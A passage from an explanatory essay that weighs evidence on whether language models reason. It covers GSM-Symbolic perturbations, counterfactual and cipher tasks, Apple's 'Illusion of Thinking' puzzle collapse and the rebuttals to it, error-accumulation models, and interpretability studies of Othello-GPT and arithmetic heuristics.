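The answer 185 is what we would expect from a model that had learned to subtract whatever a problem mentions after "but". In another problem, a customer buys 24 erasers at \$6.75, 10 notebooks at \$11 and some paper for \$19, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The customer should pay \$291. o1-preview took off 10% and answered \$261.90, though the prices given were the current ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that models also tend to multiply when a problem mentions a "discount", whatever the context. These shallow heuristics work on most school problems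 but not on these.

Solved examples didn't help much. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra sentence, so the model could have copied the steps and put in the new numbers. The models in the main comparison did no better, though some weaker ones improved a lot. As Ivanova and colleagues point out, this is hard to reconcile with the theory that models match patterns, because these models failed to match a pattern in the prompt.

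Another explanation is that the models took the extra sentence to be relevant because people don't usually mention things for no reason. Someone who says that five kiwis were small may mean to leave them out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes a new run in March 2026 that tested this explanation on GPT-4o, in the version from the time of the original paper, and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

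The original problems with irrelevant sentences were never made public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added sentence was truly irrelevant, and approved only 117. For example, it approved the detail that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, but rejected the detail that some of a player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On the approved problems, accuracy fell by at most two points for all three models, too little to distinguish from chance.

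GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the model hadn't changed since 2024. If it can ignore a sentence about siblings, it doesn't turn every number in a problem into a calculation. With only 117 problems, the test could easily have missed a drop of three or four points, but not a drop of 30 points.

But the filter is questionable. GPT-5.5 also rejected a sentence saying that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which doesn't seem ambiguous if the problem gives the current price. A model that is easily misled by a sentence may also be more likely to call it ambiguous. If so, the filter removed the sentences that would have misled the models. The two models that judged the sentences often disagreed, with one approving 12% and the other 36%, although the drops were negligible by either standard. People should have judged the sentences, preferably before anyone knew which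 problems the models got wrong.

Ambiguity can't explain all of the original results either, because small kiwis still count as kiwis and last year's prices don't change what a customer pays today. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* gives good reason to think the original figures overstate the problem, but it doesn't show that the models made no real mistakes.

Irrelevant information still causes trouble in longer tasks. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as deliveries, with noise mixed into the information they received. In most settings, the noise hurt models that wrote out their thinking more than models that didn't. The written reasoning showed that these models often failed to filter out the noise and sometimes invented details to make sense of it, so being better at explaining things may also make a model better at explaining information it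 should have ignored.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A more demanding test changes a task's rules as well as its wording. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that models did well and changed an assumption that people normally leave unstated. Ordinary addition uses base 10, where a column carries when it reaches ten. In base 9, it carries at nine, so 27 + 62 makes 100, but the method is otherwise the same. In other tasks, the knights and bishops in a chess game swapped starting places, a programming language counted list items from one instead of zero, or a guitar had one or two strings tuned differently.

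A model might fail because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question about the rule itself, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (20). A model that answers this correctly and still gets the addition wrong understands base 9 but can't apply it reliably.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all from 2023 or earlier. On most tasks, the models did better than chance under the new rules, but much worse than under the usual ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but often also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. This conclusion is more careful than saying that the models recite, and it fits the results better, because a model that only recited would have done no better than chance under the new rules.

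Even so, the drop doesn't show how much of the skill was general. Someone who has added in base 10 all their life might answer 89 to the base-9 problem 27 + 62 out of habit, even though they know how base 9 works. A general method that competes with a strong habit produces the same pattern of results as a mixture of a general method and a narrow one. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether the errors match the answers the habit would produce.

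In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the linguist Thomas McCoy and four colleagues predicted that language models, because they are trained to predict text, would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. One of these tasks is decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Moving each letter back decodes any message equally well, whether or not it makes sense, but the models in the study did better when the message made sense.

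McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview. It did much better than the earlier models overall, but it decoded only 47% of the least probable messages, compared with 92% of the most probable ones. It also wrote a longer hidden chain of thought for the improbable ones. It got 99.9% right on the rare task of forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, almost the same as with first letters. The earlier models had done much worse on rare versions of common tasks. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks more difficult, some of the gap between common and rare versions returned. For instance, when all the words began with the same letter, o1-preview was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

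This is better evidence about mechanism than a drop in accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, because a theory about how the models work predicted which problems they would find hard. It shows that the probability of a text affects the models' answers where it shouldn't, but not that they have no general method. A person decoding a message letter by letter would also notice slips more easily in "the cat sat" than in a string of unrelated words. And since o1-preview got nearly half of the least probable messages right, it must have been doing something other than guessing likely sentences.

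These experiments are good evidence that models from 2023 and 2024 depended on familiar text and rules, though o1-preview depended on them less than its predecessors did. Making the same claim about a model from 2026 would require running the tests on that model.

### Leaked problems and new ones

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its problems and solutions may be in the training data of many models. Mirzadeh and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the drop. If it is the reason, the drop is weaker evidence about how models solve problems than it seems. Suppose a model can work out 80 of the 100 original problems and has memorised the answers to another ten. It will score 90% on the originals and 80% on the new versions. The ten-point drop comes entirely from the memorised answers, so it isn't evidence about how the model solved the other 80.

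Leaks of test problems into training data can also hide a weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the 5,000 problems generated from them, so newer models, from late 2024 on, may have been trained on them. A good score on the published problems in 2026 is therefore less impressive than it would have been in 2024. A repeat of the test would be more reliable with new templates, kept private until the models have answered.

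Another approach is to replace the pairs of problems with entirely new ones, which can also be harder. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* points out that a good score on school arithmetic doesn't show that a model can do advanced mathematics or formal reasoning. The post refers readers to harder tests, including FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. If nobody has published a problem or its solution, a model that solves it can't have looked the answer up. Success would refute the comparison with the table machine, at least for those problems, and would be hard to explain by a simple cue such as subtracting whatever follows "but".

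But a problem that has never appeared before may still be solvable with a standard technique once someone recognises its type. To count a result on new problems as evidence of a general procedure, one would need to know how far the problems differ from published ones. Test conditions also matter, such as whether the model could run programs, how many attempts it had, and whether its developers had trained it on problems from the same series. If a program helps solve a problem by searching through thousands of candidate solutions, the score reflects the whole system and not the language model alone.

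### How people would do

All of these tests compare a model with an ideal reasoner, who never makes a mistake because a name or number has changed, although real people do. Ivanova and colleagues point out that people forget to carry and copy numbers wrongly, and that nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that people's results vary, but they believe the variation is extremely small for simple school problems, especially when people can write down their working. Neither group gives measurements.

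This gap is serious because the conclusion depends on it. If careful pupils solved 95% of both the original problems and the variants, an eight-point drop for a model would point to a real difference in how it works, but if the pupils also dropped by eight points, the model's drop would suggest only that the variants are harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues are probably right about changes to names alone, since it's hard to see why a pupil who can solve a problem about Anna would fail when it is about Omar. Their conclusion is less clear for larger numbers, and even less so for irrelevant sentences. Pupils learn that school problems rarely contain a number they don't need, so some would surely subtract the small kiwis.

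It would not be hard to give pupils different versions of the same templates, with pencil, paper and enough time, and compare their errors with those of the models. The kinds of error would matter as much as the totals, because people who forget to carry a digit and models that wrongly subtract the small kiwis from the total might get the same score for very different reasons.

### Which claims fail

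Some sweeping claims were already contradicted by the results people cite for them. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original problems and 94.9% on the new versions, and o1-mini did slightly better on the new ones, so not all language models fail when the numbers in a problem change. Nor do all of them fail on rare versions of common tasks, since o1-preview could handle the rare version of the acronym task. And if the filtered problems were fair, GPT-4o could ignore irrelevant sentences in 2024, so it is false that no language model can.

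Narrower claims, about particular models under particular conditions, have held up better, since a newer model's success doesn't make them false. Several small models from 2023 and 2024 lost accuracy when the numbers in a problem changed, and two of them may have been repeating patterns. The models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2023 relied partly on the usual rules of a task. o1-preview was better at producing probable text than improbable text, and it also deducted 10% from a bill for no good reason.

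The universal mechanism claim is harder to settle with such tests. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* accepts that models come close to people at choosing the explanation that best fits a short story, but says they do this by recognising patterns that agree with human preferences. One could test that by changing a detail of the story, as with Bob and the spilt coffee. If a model kept choosing the old explanation, that would support the claim for that model, but if it switched, a defender could say that it had learned a subtler pattern. As in Gilestro's concession test, the defender would have to commit to something beforehand, here a pattern specified in enough detail to predict a problem that the model will get wrong.

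## Testing "the illusion of thinking" with longer puzzles

Another way to look for a general procedure is to keep a problem's rules and make the problem longer. Someone who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length, with occasional slips, whereas the table machine stops at 99. In June 2025, six Apple researchers, four of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, applied this idea to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave the models puzzles that can grow to any size and found that beyond a certain size the models almost never solved them.

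### Four puzzles

The researchers chose puzzles because they suspected that models had already seen many published mathematics problems. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower. One possible reason is that the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves |
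| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Row $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order, moving only top blocks | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

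Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with a version that answers without a long chain of thought. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and off, and paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Some also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. It could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and could not run programs. A simulator checked each answer move by move. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it a failure.

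### What happened as the puzzles grew

Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it, which the researchers call a collapse. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude's thinking mode was nearly perfect with five disks, and the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight.

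The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse. Most were still well below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

The simulator could also check the solutions Claude tried in its chain of thought, so the researchers could see when it found the right one. On easy puzzles, Claude often found it early and then went on to explore wrong ones. Claude solved the two-disk puzzle, which takes three moves, and then went over the same solution six times. On medium puzzles it tended to find the solution late, and on the hardest it never did.

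In another test, the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. Accuracy hardly improved, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following a method should take less work than discovering one. The result is striking for Tower of Hanoi, where the supplied method determines every move. It is much less striking for Checker Jumping, where the method was to try each possible move and back out of dead ends, so the model still had to do all the searching.

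### The title, the conclusions and the headlines

"The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that reasoning models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". This leaves open what the models do below those thresholds, and the paper doesn't argue for the broader claim its title suggests, that they only appear to think. It adds that the results may point to "fundamental barriers", and warns that the puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

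Some critics went further and took the results as conclusive evidence that the models were stochastic parrots, according to Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The Wall Street Journal's headline was about why superintelligent AI would not take over any time soon. Twenty-five attempts at each size of four puzzles are weak evidence for a forecast about a whole technology. People who use the phrase "the illusion of thinking" may mean the paper's title, its conclusion or this forecast, so it helps to check which.

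### How small errors add up

A long solution can fail even if the model is very good at each step. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other moves, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of solving Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks in the fewest moves is then:

$$p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
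| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the same model solves most seven-disk puzzles but almost no twelve-disk ones. The drop looks sudden on a graph partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round and ask how long a task can be before the chance of a perfect result drops to $s$:

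$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% chance of getting every step right, this gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Small improvements in accuracy per step can therefore make a large difference to long tasks.

They argue that the models Apple tested failed at carrying out a plan (*execution*), not at working out what to do (*planning*). To study execution alone, they gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word and added its number to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But when they had to answer without intermediate steps, even the best model in this test got the whole sequence right less than half the time by turn 15.

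Reasoning models completed many more steps. In a version that required many steps in one reply, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

If the failures on Tower of Hanoi are like this, they are weak evidence that the models can't reason, since a person who miscopies a number after 400 correct deductions has still made those deductions. Shojaee and colleagues could reply that reasoning, as they define it, includes carrying out steps reliably, and the models did fall short of that. But then the claim that models can't reason means little more than that they make mistakes in long tasks.

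### What the simple calculation does not explain

The calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same, but Apple's figures show that it doesn't. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. That suggests about one error every 40 moves, a rate at which a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time. Claude solved it almost every time. With ten disks, Claude got through more than 100 moves before its first mistake, but with twelve it sometimes made one before move 50. If each move carried the same small risk, the opening moves of a longer puzzle shouldn't be harder.

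Sinha and colleagues found that error rates can rise because of mistakes in a model's earlier turns. The more wrong totals they planted in the record of those turns, the more new mistakes the model made at turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but not with reasoning models. Since the collapse Apple reported also affected reasoning models, this effect can't be the main explanation for it.

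Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different one. When a text contains many similar tokens, such as long rows of digits, the network has to pick out the few that matter at each step. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it does this slightly inaccurately, and that the inaccuracies build up over the length of the text until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. With some further assumptions they derive a formula for accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$:

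$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here $r$ measures how noisy the network is, $q$ is roughly the number of ways it could plausibly go wrong, and $\gamma$ and $\Gamma$ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. When $q = 2$ the formula becomes much simpler:

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. So in this model accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster, much as it did in Apple's Tower of Hanoi results.

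Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including reversing a list, with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. One of them works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the models, but they have published their data.

None of this explains the failures on the river crossings. With three pairs, the shortest solution has only 11 crossings, and the first illegal move came as early as the fourth. A model that slipped only occasionally, getting 99.9% of its moves right, would complete 11 moves in 99% of its attempts. It would have to get about one move in four wrong to fail nearly every time.

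Shojaee and colleagues reproduce some of Claude's reasoning on a puzzle with only two pairs, which gives some idea of what went wrong. Claude rejected several legal crossings because of conflicts that didn't exist. It then wrongly accepted as legal a plan that put the first actor on the far bank with the second actor's agent while his own agent was on the near bank. The prompt already contained a correct solution for two pairs, as an example of how to format an answer. Claude could have copied it, so this failure is odd even for a system that only matches patterns.

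Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossing puzzles are rare on the internet, so the models were trained on few of them, while Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise. If that is right, the models relied on familiar solutions. This claim about the mechanism is plausible, but they didn't test it by, for example, counting such puzzles in a model's training data.

### Objections to the test

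The reply that spread most widely was meant as a joke. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Kellogg (2025) quotes, on Bluesky, Lawsen's later explanation that he had intended "obvious satire". Lawsen realised he had misjudged it when a researcher told him that real conference submissions are often about as good. The first version contained mistakes, including a wrong description of its own formula for counting tokens, which Lawsen later corrected. Some of the paper's objections to Apple's test are still worth considering, because there is better evidence for them elsewhere.

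One possible explanation for the failures is that the models reached their token limit. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks in a revised version of their paper. Even 12 may be too many, because the models were prompted to include a complete list of moves in both their reasoning and their answer, and two lists for 12 disks also take about 82,000 tokens. But the limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where a full list takes about 2,600 tokens.

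Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection that the models could solve the puzzle but lacked space to write the answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. They ran ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, although no single answer was long. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but kept shifting disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal. These results are good evidence against the objection.

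A related suggestion is that models understand the pattern but choose not to write it all out. Some end an answer by remarking that the pattern continues. If a simulator scores such an answer as a failure, the score doesn't distinguish stopping early from being unable to continue. However, the first illegal move in Apple's tests usually came early in the solution, and a decision to save space doesn't explain an illegal move.

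The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. In the original experiment, the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had a boat for three people, which makes them unsolvable. An answer that correctly called them impossible would have scored zero. In general, a puzzle with a boat for $k$ people is solvable exactly when $k$ is at least 4 or there are at most $2k - 1$ pairs. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They reply that their conclusion still holds because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

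Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the test with only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across the river with a boat that held four. It also had little trouble when the boat held two, the size Apple used for three pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the crossings all follow the same pattern. The boat holds four, so one pair can row each of the others across in turn and come back together, which keeps every actor with his own agent. This takes $2 \times 100 - 3 = 197$ crossings. The result still refutes the idea that models can't write out a long solution without a mistake. The puzzles with four or five pairs test planning better, and the model often failed them.

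Another objection is that models had to list every move. Someone can know how to solve Tower of Hanoi and still make a mistake in a list of a thousand moves, so a program that prints the solution might be fairer evidence of understanding. Lawsen asked several models for such a program for 15 disks and reports very high accuracy, but from too few attempts to be reliable. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues liken the request to let models run code to a student's complaint about solving integrals by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands.

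The comparison is fair, but it also applies to their own test. An examiner testing whether a student understands a method wouldn't set a thousand-step question and give no marks for an answer with one slip. Knowing a method and carrying it out accurately are separate abilities, and a test that combines them can't show which one is missing. Shojaee and colleagues recorded the first illegal move, which gives more information than the total score.

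Models normally draw their tokens at random, so the researchers also tested whether chance caused the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 again, this time making it always pick the most probable token. It still collapsed, and with eight disks it did slightly worse than the 18% it had solved before. This shows that random choice of tokens wasn't the cause. Small errors could still have been adding up, because a network can make mistakes without any randomness and might make the same ones every time.

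### Marcus's defence

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has criticised neural networks for decades, sided with Apple in a Guardian article whose headline described billion-dollar AIs breaking down over puzzles a child can do. He also wrote *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary on the Apple paper. He argues that because a conventional program of a few lines solves Tower of Hanoi every time, an expensive system that can't do so isn't a sound basis for more general intelligence.

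A language model can write and run the short program itself, which is a better answer to Marcus than pointing out that people also lose track of long solutions. That point doesn't answer him, because people use computers for long calculations to avoid such mistakes. Marcus could correctly respond that the reliability then comes from the program. This would matter if he were asking what the network can do alone, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to use the whole system. His defence is therefore a good reason for caution about models that work without tools, whether or not they reason.

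### An earlier study with better evidence about method

The argument over long problems predates reasoning models. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time.

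They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it on solutions with every intermediate step written out.

Unlike Apple's researchers, Dziri and colleagues knew what was in this additional training data, so they could look for signs of how the model got its answers. They drew each calculation as a diagram of small steps, each depending on earlier ones. For 7 × 49, the steps include 7 × 9 = 63, writing the 3 and carrying the 6. New problems that the model solved correctly usually shared larger parts of their diagrams with the training data than those it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the model matched pieces of calculations it had seen before.

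The model's written working supports this. For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size left out of the additional training, 82% of the correct answers followed working with at least one mistake. If the working had produced the answer, a mistake in it would usually have made the answer wrong. The models also often got the last digit right when the rest was wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it as a separate rule without learning to multiply.

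This is much more direct evidence for a claim about mechanism than a falling score is, though it concerns models from 2023. Dziri and colleagues also proved that, if errors are independent and recovery from them is rare, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps. The proof applies to any system that makes such errors, including the slipping machine, so it can't show whether a system is matching pieces or using a general method. It also doesn't establish that real models make independent errors, and Raju and Netrapalli dispute that they do.

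### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, a system built on a small language model solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used GPT-4.1-mini, a model that isn't a reasoning model. The researchers split the puzzle so that each call to the model asked for one move. Each prompt gave the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, and a program passed both to the next call.

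The program asked for each move several times and accepted an answer when it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes agree, the chance that the right answer gets $k$ votes ahead first is:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

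With $p$ = 0.999 and $k$ = 3, the program would accept a wrong move about once in a billion. Its chance of completing the whole puzzle would be 99.9%, compared with about $10^{-456}$ without voting. The formula assumes that errors in separate calls are independent, which was roughly true. When the researchers ran 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move went wrong both times. A few moves were harder, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting.

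Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate per move for puzzles of different sizes and found it very stable, so individual moves don't become much harder as disks are added. The collapse in Apple's test probably had more to do with keeping track of a long solution in one continuous text than with the larger number of disks.

The result doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini could solve the puzzle by itself, because people supplied the strategy and decided how to divide up the task, and an ordinary program kept the record and counted votes. The strategy was the one that models most often suggest when nobody supplies one, but suggesting a strategy is easier than following it a million times. Meyerson and colleagues say they leave the question of whether models really reason to philosophers.

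Their test supplied a different method from Apple's, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict Apple's finding that a supplied method didn't help. Apple's method was recursive: to move eight disks, first move seven, and to do that, first move six. Anyone who follows it has to remember which of these smaller tasks are unfinished. Other methods for Tower of Hanoi don't require this. One is to alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Following this rule requires knowing only the present position and the last move. The models Apple tested might have done better with such a rule, even without voting. *LEAD* (March 2026) could help to settle this. It supplies the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asks for the position after every move, which makes it possible to tell a badly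 chosen move from a mistake in recording its result.

More recent models still have trouble when they work without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a collapse on nine kinds of puzzle, with GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview among the models tested. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two leading models failed on problems with many dependent steps when they had no tools, and did far better when they could write and run code. The claim that language models can't solve long problems is therefore false for many products people use, but it is still a fair description of some of the models inside them when they have no tools.

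### Which claim the puzzles support

The Apple study supports a claim about reliability. When several reasoning models from early 2025 wrote out whole solutions without tools, they nearly always failed at Tower of Hanoi beyond about eight or nine disks, and most failed at river crossings with three pairs. The objections apply to the impossible puzzles and the longest ones, but not to these results.

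The evidence for a mechanism claim differs from puzzle to puzzle. On Tower of Hanoi, the models behaved much like the slipping machine, which uses the right method but loses accuracy on long problems. They could also have been following a memorised solution and losing their place, which would produce similar scores. On river crossings, their early mistakes and false alarms suggest that they lacked a reliable way to check that puzzle's rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's later success with two-person boats suggests that this was a weakness of particular models.

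Nothing in the study supports a substrate claim. Shojaee and colleagues mention the Chinese room argument when they explain why they didn't allow tools, but an ordinary computer program would pass their test.

Changing the starting position would reveal more about how a model solves the puzzle than adding another disk. Seven disks can stand on three pegs in $3^7 = 2{,}187$ legal ways, and the shortest solution from the usual start passes through only 128 of them. A memorised list of the usual moves would not help a model starting from most of the other positions, but a general method would work from any of them. Researchers could test models on familiar and unfamiliar positions that are the same number of moves from the goal, so that length does not affect the comparison, and see whether they make more mistakes from the unfamiliar ones.

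## Testing claims about shallow heuristics by looking inside the model

The tests so far infer a model's method from its answers, but researchers can also examine the method more directly. A neural network is a computer program, so anyone who has its weights can record every number it computes while producing an answer. *Interpretability* is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. Researchers can use it to distinguish systems that give the same answers by different methods, such as Block's lookup-table machine and a machine that follows general rules. But the record for one short question can contain millions of unlabelled numbers, and what researchers find there depends on what they look for.

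### What to decide before looking

Researchers should decide which procedures would count as reasoning on a task before looking inside the model, because otherwise almost any finding could support either side. For addition, carrying from column to column obviously counts. Accepting only that would be too strict, because someone who adds 36 and 59 by taking 36 + 60 = 96 and subtracting one has also worked out the answer. It would be fairer to count any procedure that gets the right answers across a stated range of problems without storing an answer for each one.

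Testing these claims also requires defining a shallow heuristic. A heuristic is shallow if the features it uses don't determine the right answer outside familiar cases, as with BERT's reliance on shared words.

A rule can be simple, memorised or incomplete without being shallow. Most people know by heart that 6 + 9 ends in 5. That last digit is the same for any two whole numbers ending in 6 and 9, because the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum. The rule that two odd numbers have an even sum never fails, although it leaves half of all whole numbers as possible answers. A system could combine several such rules into a sound method, so finding many simple rules inside a model doesn't show that its method is shallow.

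### Reading a game board from a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as C5 or D6, in order, without the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. When tested on games that did open with C5, its top prediction was illegal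 0.02% of the time, so it wasn't repeating memorised games.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a *probe*, a small program trained to extract a fact from a network's internal activity. They ran Othello-GPT on many games and recorded its activity after each move. They paired each record with the true state of the board and trained the probe on 80% of the pairs to classify a given square as black, white or empty. On the other 20%, the best probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% of squares when applied to a network with random weights, so the information came mostly from what Othello-GPT had learned.

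A simpler kind of probe, which could only take weighted sums of the network's activity, was wrong at least 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and found that the results depend on whether researchers label each disc as black or white, or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. A failed probe may therefore show only that researchers looked for the information in the wrong form, not that the network lacks a clear representation of the board.

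A more serious limitation is that a successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. A car's speedometer accurately shows the car's speed, but pushing the needle down doesn't slow the car. Similarly, a network might represent the board as a by-product and choose its moves by some other method. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe may be able to read several different descriptions from the same activity, and that it can't show which of them the network uses.

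An *intervention* can show this. Li and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe decoded a different board, for example with the disc on E6 black instead of white, and then let the network continue. The altered board allows different moves, so the predictions should change to match it if the network uses this representation, and stay the same if it doesn't. They had to repeat the change in several layers because later layers partly reversed it using information from earlier moves. They report that they could control the network's predictions this way.

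Othello-GPT is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that training on prediction can teach only surface statistics. It has a model of the world in the weak sense of an internal state that tracks how things are and affects its output, although its world is a board game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, also learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

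Finding a representation of the board inside a network doesn't show how the network works it out. According to a 2024 analysis that Vafa and colleagues cite, an Othello model uses many separate heuristics to do this. Both findings can be true, since many local rules about which discs change colour could together produce an accurate board.

### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) do arithmetic. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". For Llama3-8B, they used numbers up to 1,000 so that each was a single token and the model had to produce the whole answer in one run.

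The researchers used *activation patching* to find which components of the network mattered. They ran the model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with the saved version. If the correct answer, 158, became less probable and the answer to the first problem, 38, became more probable, that component mattered. They repeated this for each component and kept the ones that mattered. When they replaced the activity of all the others with its average, the model still achieved 96% of its full performance, by a measure based on how highly it scored the correct answer.

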